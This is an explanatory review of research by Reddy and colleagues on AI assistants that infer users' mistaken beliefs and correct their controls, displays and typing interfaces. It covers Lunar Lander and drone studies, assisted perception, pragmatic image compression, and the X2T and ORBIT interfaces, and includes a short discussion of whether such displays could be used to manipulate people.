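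Their method estimates this imagined road from tasks whose goals are already known. It gives each task its own set of Q-values, because each has its own rewards, but all the tasks share one model of the imagined dynamics. The program adjusts the Q-values and the dynamics together to minimize

−log P(the person's actions) + (ρ/2) × (squared violations of the soft Bellman equation)

The first term favors Q-values that make the person's actions likely. The second, weighted by ρ, requires those Q-values to follow from the task's known rewards and the imagined dynamics. Neither term uses the outcomes of her actions, since only what she expected to happen matters.

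A single task is not enough to infer what someone believes the buttons do. If she only ever steers toward one target, any action she takes is consistent with believing that every button leads straight to it. Once she has steered toward several targets with the same buttons, no such belief fits all her actions. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the outcomes she might expect to ones that some action could really produce.

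They tested the method on simulated users whose false beliefs they had chosen. One user moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the buttons mixed up, and the method's estimates became more accurate as the number of targets grew. The method also made inverse reinforcement learning work on this user's demonstrations, where the standard version had failed. Another user steered a sliding object as if it had no inertia, a mistake psychologists have found in people's judgments about moving objects. The method recovered this belief correctly.

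An assistant can use the imagined dynamics to correct a person's controls as she acts. When she presses a button, it predicts what she expects to happen, then chooses the action whose real result is closest to that, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a player taps a thruster to tilt her lander gently, but the thruster is stronger than she thinks. The assistant picks an action that will produce a gentle tilt. It needs a model of the real dynamics, but not of where she wants to land. It also needs no rewards or other feedback from her, unlike the assistant Reddy built earlier that year with reinforcement learning.

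### Twelve players and a slower game

Reddy and colleagues tried this on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, each for 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without. The players and the program were both given the target, one of nine landing sites, so the program only had to infer how the players thought the game worked. Unassisted players usually crashed or flew out of bounds. The imagined game that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real one and had weaker forces.

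With assistance, the players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. The lander moved 30 percent more slowly on average, and the rate of actions rose from 18 per minute to 84, which let players steady the craft by switching quickly between thrusters. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while their agreement with "My actions were carried out" hardly changed. The game was still hard, and agreement with "I didn't crash" rose only from 1.17 to 3.

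It is less certain that the program correctly inferred what the players believed. A player who knew how fast the lander fell but could not react in time might act much like one who thought the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The assistance could help in either case.

The assistance was also less personal than it sounds. The researchers trained each player's assistant on the pooled attempts of earlier players, so that some players could begin with the assisted attempts. They later fitted a model to each player's own attempts and got the same result. The players may well have shared one misconception, but the program chose from only 100 random settings of the game's physics, which may have been too few to distinguish between the players' beliefs.

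### Why the goals have to be known

The method depends on knowing the goals during training, for a theoretical reason. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns her rewards into actions and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

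The driver who slid through the junction may have wanted to stop and misjudged the ice, or she may have wanted to slide and judged it correctly. She may also be someone who always acts against her own goals, in which case she wanted the opposite of whatever her driving achieved. Observing more of her driving cannot show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same driving on every road.

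Scientists usually deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Some of the shortest programs describe absurd pairs, such as a person who wants nothing but acts as she does anyway, or one who wants only to do exactly what she does. Flipping the sign of both a sensible reward and its planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. They also claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they support this with informal arguments about how intricate human biases are. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that these can't come from watching behavior alone.

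Reddy and colleagues make two such assumptions. They tell the player where to land, which fixes the reward, and they assume she plans well for the physics she imagines, which leaves only those imagined physics to estimate. Using several training tasks helps because their goals are known; adding tasks with unknown goals would not get around the theorem. They write that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the right dynamics too hard to find. In their grid experiment, a rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

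This solution suits a video game or a robot arm, where an experimenter can set practice tasks. It works only if the person tries to do what she was told and brings the same beliefs to her own tasks. The beliefs must also be simple. In tasks with continuous motion, the imagined dynamics had at most seven adjustable parameters, such as engine power and game speed, and Reddy and colleagues say that more parameters would require a better way to rule out false explanations. They assume that the beliefs don't change, which is reasonable for someone who has practiced with a machine and still finds it awkward, but a beginner's beliefs may change after each failed attempt.

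## Assisting people through their controls and displays

To learn a player's mistaken beliefs, Reddy's program had to know where she was trying to land. In everyday use, nobody tells the machine the goal. In his thesis, Reddy gives the example of an operator searching for a herd of animals with a camera drone. She decides where to fly as she watches the video, and the drone receives only her joystick movements. An assistant could guess her destination and finish the flight for her, but if her errors are systematic, it will guess wrong and send the drone to the wrong place.

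Reddy's assistants help at every step but let the person choose the goal. SQIL and ReQueST, by contrast, need people only during training, after which the agent acts alone. An assistant that helps fly a drone needs the operator's commands throughout each flight, because the operator may want something different each time.

### Shared autonomy

Earlier methods for sharing control usually relied on a dynamics model, a list of possible goals and a model of how the person acts when pursuing each one. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) replaced all three with learned Q-values. The network that estimates them takes the machine's situation and the person's current command as inputs.

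The command gives the assistant information that its sensors don't. In Lunar Lander, the player sees the two flags that mark the landing site, but the assistant does not. If she steers left, the site is probably on the left. The assistant learns this rule rather than being programmed with it, because following her steering tends to end in a successful landing, and over many attempts the Q-values come to reflect that.

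The reward has two parts. A designer writes the first, which penalizes speed and tilt because they are dangerous wherever the player wants to land. The second is feedback at the end of the attempt, with a large reward for landing at the right site and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds.

The assistant could simply take the action with the highest Q-value. But people steer by watching what their commands do. If the machine keeps ignoring them, their commands get worse, and the assistant loses its only source of information about the goal. So it takes the action closest to the command among those that are good enough, meaning those that satisfy

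Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) × (Q_max − Q_min)

Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest Q-values in the current situation, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the assistant tolerates.

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 8 and 2. Subtracting the lowest value from each gives 8, 6 and 0. If α is 0.5, the cutoff is 4, so the first two actions pass, and a player who commands the second one gets it. If α is 0.2, the cutoff is 6.4 and only the best action passes. At α = 1, the player gets whatever she commands. At α = 0, the assistant always takes the action it rates highest, though her commands still affect the ratings.

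Without the subtraction, the rule would fail for negative Q-values. If they were −10, −12 and −18, half of the best value would be −5, which no action reaches. Subtracting the lowest gives 8, 6 and 0 again. But the subtraction also makes the result depend on the worst action available, so a given α doesn't guarantee a given level of safety. If a disastrous fourth action with a Q-value of −1,000 were added to the original three, all three would pass at α = 0.5, even the one worth 2.

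### Simulated pilots and human players

Reddy and colleagues first tested the assistant with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander. The laggy pilot flew well but, like someone with slow reactions, had an 85 percent chance of repeating its last action at each step. The noisy pilot pressed random buttons 30 percent of the time. Another pilot steered toward the landing site but never fired the main engine.

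| Pilot | Success alone | Success with assistant | Crashes alone | Crashes with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| No main engine | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| None | – | 3% | – | 16% |

The laggy pilot and the assistant did better together than either did alone. The assistant prevented most of the laggy pilot's crashes but recovered only about a quarter of its lost landings, measured against a pilot with no handicap, which succeeded 72 percent of the time.

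There was less evidence that the assistant adapts to a particular pilot. An assistant trained without a pilot helped the laggy pilot about as much as one trained with that pilot. Only the pilot that never fired the main engine clearly needed an assistant trained with it. Reddy and colleagues also found that when the possible goals are known, inferring the goal explicitly works better than feeding raw commands to the network.

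Twelve people then played 30 games with the assistant and 30 without. The researchers strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard, and set α to 0.6 for everyone. With the assistant, every player succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. They descended smoothly instead of dropping suddenly and correcting late. Players found the assistant helpful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and they thought it slowed the descent too much to keep the craft stable.

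The player and assistant together also succeeded more often than the assistant alone, but they crashed more often too, probably because an assistant that doesn't know where to land can avoid crashing by not landing. In the simulations, the assistant alone neither succeeded nor crashed in about 82 percent of its attempts. Some extra crashes may be acceptable in a game if the task gets done more often, but they might not be with passengers on board, and α would have to be chosen accordingly.

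Four people tried the method on a real drone. They had to land it on a pad within 30 seconds with its camera facing an object such as a red chair. The assistant was given the location of the pad but not the person's target object. People working alone rarely reached the pad. With the assistant, they turned the camera toward the object and then let go of the controls while the assistant flew the drone to the pad. They succeeded significantly more often than they did alone, and more often than the assistant did alone, but again with more crashes than the assistant alone. Landing beside the pad counted as a crash.

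Reddy and colleagues call the drone evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants. The study also provides little evidence about the cutoff rule, because the pilot and the assistant took turns with full control. α was 1 while the pilot was pressing a key and 0 otherwise. The study shows that taking turns this way can work on a physical machine, but not that the assistant can correct a pilot's commands on one.

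Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) later used the Lunar Lander data in *First Contact* to measure how strongly each player's commands affected what happened next. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many commands, which reduced players' influence over the next moment. Surprisingly, it increased their influence over how the game ended, because players can't steer a lander after it crashes. This trade may suit people who want help reaching a destination, but not those who care about the path itself.

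### A later method without rewards

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, object that this kind of assistant needs a reward for each task and a person's commands during training. Because training takes many attempts, researchers often simulate the user, and the assistant may then work poorly with real people. The objection applies only partly to Reddy's study, which first trained the assistant without a pilot, then adjusted it with data from the real players.

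Their own assistant needs only demonstrations. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. They train the model on what an expert did in each situation, without including the expert's goal. When a person gives a command, the program adds some noise to it and the model removes the noise, which moves the command toward something the expert might have done. A little noise leaves most of the command intact, but too much erases it, and the assistant then acts toward any goal that appears in the demonstrations.

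In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous thrusters, this raised a laggy pilot's success rate from 21 to 75 percent. The figures aren't directly comparable with Reddy's because the controls differ. Seventeen people improved much less, from 2 to 32 percent, and still crashed 61 percent of the time. In the simulated tests, a pilot that never touched the controls succeeded 27 percent of the time with the assistant and crashed 19 percent of the time. If the settings were similar, human input increased crashes much more than successful landings.

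The method did better on a real robot arm, which people used to place a disk on one of two posts. Success rose from 89 to 100 percent, and attempts took about a third less time. However, it can only help with goals that the demonstrations include, whereas Reddy's assistant can learn a new goal from feedback.

### Correcting what a person sees

People also make mistakes because they misjudge the situation. A pilot who doesn't notice that her craft is tilting will correct it too late, however well she understands the controls. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) changed people's displays but not their commands.

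The assistant first works out the true situation from its sensors. It then uses a model of how the person interprets what she sees to choose the display that should bring her beliefs closest to its own, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, if she perceives only half of any tilt, the assistant shows 20 degrees when the craft is tilted by 10.

When the researchers don't know how a person misreads the display, the program infers this from her earlier attempts at known tasks. Reddy's 2018 method similarly inferred mistaken beliefs about dynamics, or what an action will do, but here the mistake is about where things are now.

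Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks:

- *Reading digits.* People saw a handwritten digit one row of pixels at a time, and the assistant chose the most informative rows first. Average accuracy as the rows appeared was 74.2 percent, against 71.7 percent with rows in random order.
- *Driving with a delay.* The picture in Car Racing kept freezing for a few frames. The assistant filled the gaps with its prediction of the current view, and people stayed on the road much more.
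- *Finding the way.* People had to work out their position on a grid from messages about nearby objects, some of which were missing from their maps. The assistant learned to stop mentioning the missing ones, and people reached their goals sooner.
- *Landing level.* In Lunar Lander, the assistant learned that players underestimated tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator, by a different amount for each player. They kept the craft significantly more level.

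The lander result is the most interesting because the researchers had not introduced the error themselves. The assisted games always came last, so practice could have helped, although performance improved abruptly when the assistance began. A bigger limitation is that the researchers could not measure what players believed. An exaggerated indicator might make people react sooner even if they judge the tilt no better. Simulated users' beliefs did become more accurate, but the researchers had written the rules for how those users formed beliefs.

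### Compressing images without changing decisions

A display may also have to leave out information because the connection is slow. In *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2021) tried to compress images without changing what people do when they see them, whereas ordinary compression is designed to preserve how an image looks. For example, if someone is choosing cars by price, the system can change the paint and the background as long as they still click on the same cars.

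The system randomly shows people either an original image or a compressed version and records what they do. A discriminator network predicts which version the person saw from the original image and the person's action. Because it never receives the compressed image, it can only detect differences that changed the person's behavior. A second network learns to predict the discriminator's output from the compressed image, and the compressor learns to produce images for which the second network predicts that the person saw the original.

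Before compression, a generative model turns each image into a list of features. The compressor sends the features that matter for the task, and the receiving computer fills in the rest at random. When online workers checked photographs for glasses, the system kept the glasses and changed the faces, and it kept hats when they checked for hats.

The system needed between a quarter and a half as much data across the online tasks as the methods that did not adapt to people's behavior. It used far less data than JPEG at its lowest quality, and preserved people's decisions better for faces, about equally well for digits and less well for cars. Twelve people played Car Racing with half of the image features removed. They got about as far along the road as with uncompressed images, and much farther than when the system chose the features at random. The system had learned to keep the next bend and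 drop the road far ahead.

The system is meant to work without knowing the task, but it had considerable help in the tests. For digits and faces, the researchers used existing labels in place of people's reactions to the original images. For car prices, they labeled Ferraris unaffordable and minivans affordable. The system is also limited by its generative model, since the compressor can't keep a feature that the model lacks. One yellow sports car, for example, came out distorted before any compression.

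### Could the display manipulate people?

A program that can predict how someone will interpret a picture could use those predictions to mislead her. Reddy and colleagues write that they want to "trick" people into a correct estimate. They don't discuss manipulation directly, but their design partly addresses the risk because the assistant is meant only to give the person accurate beliefs about the situation. It doesn't need information about her goals, and she still chooses what to do.

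This differs from a display designed to make her press a particular button. But the accuracy comes from the designer's choice of target, and the same calculation would work just as well if the target were a false belief. Even an assistant meant to inform her accurately can be wrong, and she then sees its error instead of the evidence that would expose it. In the lander game, the assistant could change only the tilt indicator, so players could still check it against the picture of the craft. They had no such check in the driving game, where the assistant replaced the whole view.

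Compression has a different safeguard. The system is judged by whether the person does what she would have done with the original image, so when it succeeds, she makes her own decision. This protects her only on the task the system was trained for. A system trained on price judgments might show her a blue car when the real one is red, and she would have no reason to suspect it.

### Typing by gaze, handwriting and brain signals

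Some people can't use a keyboard but can look at a word or produce brain signals that a computer can read. The computer has to translate these signals into text, and a translation that works in the morning may fail by the afternoon because the light has changed or the person has moved. Recalibrating interrupts the user. In *X2T*, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) instead used the user's deletions of wrong words as feedback to improve the translation.

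X2T counts a selection as correct if the person keeps it and wrong if she presses backspace. It trains a reward model to predict which will happen, then combines the prediction with the existing interface:

P(select a word) ∝ P(she keeps it) × P(the existing interface selects it)

Suppose the existing interface gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "toast" 0.4. From the user's past corrections, the reward model predicts a 0.3 chance that she would keep "tea" and a 0.9 chance that she would keep "toast". X2T multiplies the two probabilities for each word, which gives 0.18 for "tea" and 0.36 for "toast". It selects words in proportion to these products, so it selects "toast" two times out of three.

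Twelve people typed by looking at one of eight buttons while a webcam watched their eyes. The existing interface became less accurate during the session, but X2T stayed accurate and did better for 10 of the 12. People used backspace correctly in 98.6 percent of selections, so the feedback was reliable. They also adapted to X2T. When the researchers trained and tested it on recordings of people using the existing interface, it did worse than when people were using X2T.

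The handwriting test used recordings from 60 people, and a program supplied the backspaces. X2T again beat the existing interface, and it learned individual styles. In a sample of four writers, versions trained on one person's writing recognized between 46 and 99.5 percent of that person's characters, but no more than about 6 percent of anyone else's.

One person with a brain implant also tried X2T. After training on 2,913 earlier selections, X2T chose correctly in 60.7 percent of 300 new ones, compared with 46.3 percent for the older interface on the same brain signals. This comparison may favor X2T, because the person produced those signals while using X2T, and people in the gaze study adapted to the interface they were using.

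X2T needs a separate, reliable way for the user to signal a mistake, such as a button, and some people with severe paralysis may not have one. It also helped less when the existing interface was good, and the researchers did not test it with the best interfaces available.

*First Contact* removed the need for feedback. Its method, MIMI, assumes that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive. It adjusts the interface to strengthen the statistical link between commands and their effects. In under 30 minutes, it made a mouse with randomly rotated directions usable for 12 people, though for some of them the cursor ended up moving in exactly the opposite direction to the mouse.

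*Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) introduced ORBIT, a method that still uses feedback but needs less new data from each person. It trains first on records of people using an existing interface, with each attempt marked as a success or failure, and then continues to learn as the person uses the new one. Twelve people steering by gaze in a simulated navigation task reached their goals more often with ORBIT than with the interface that had produced the records.
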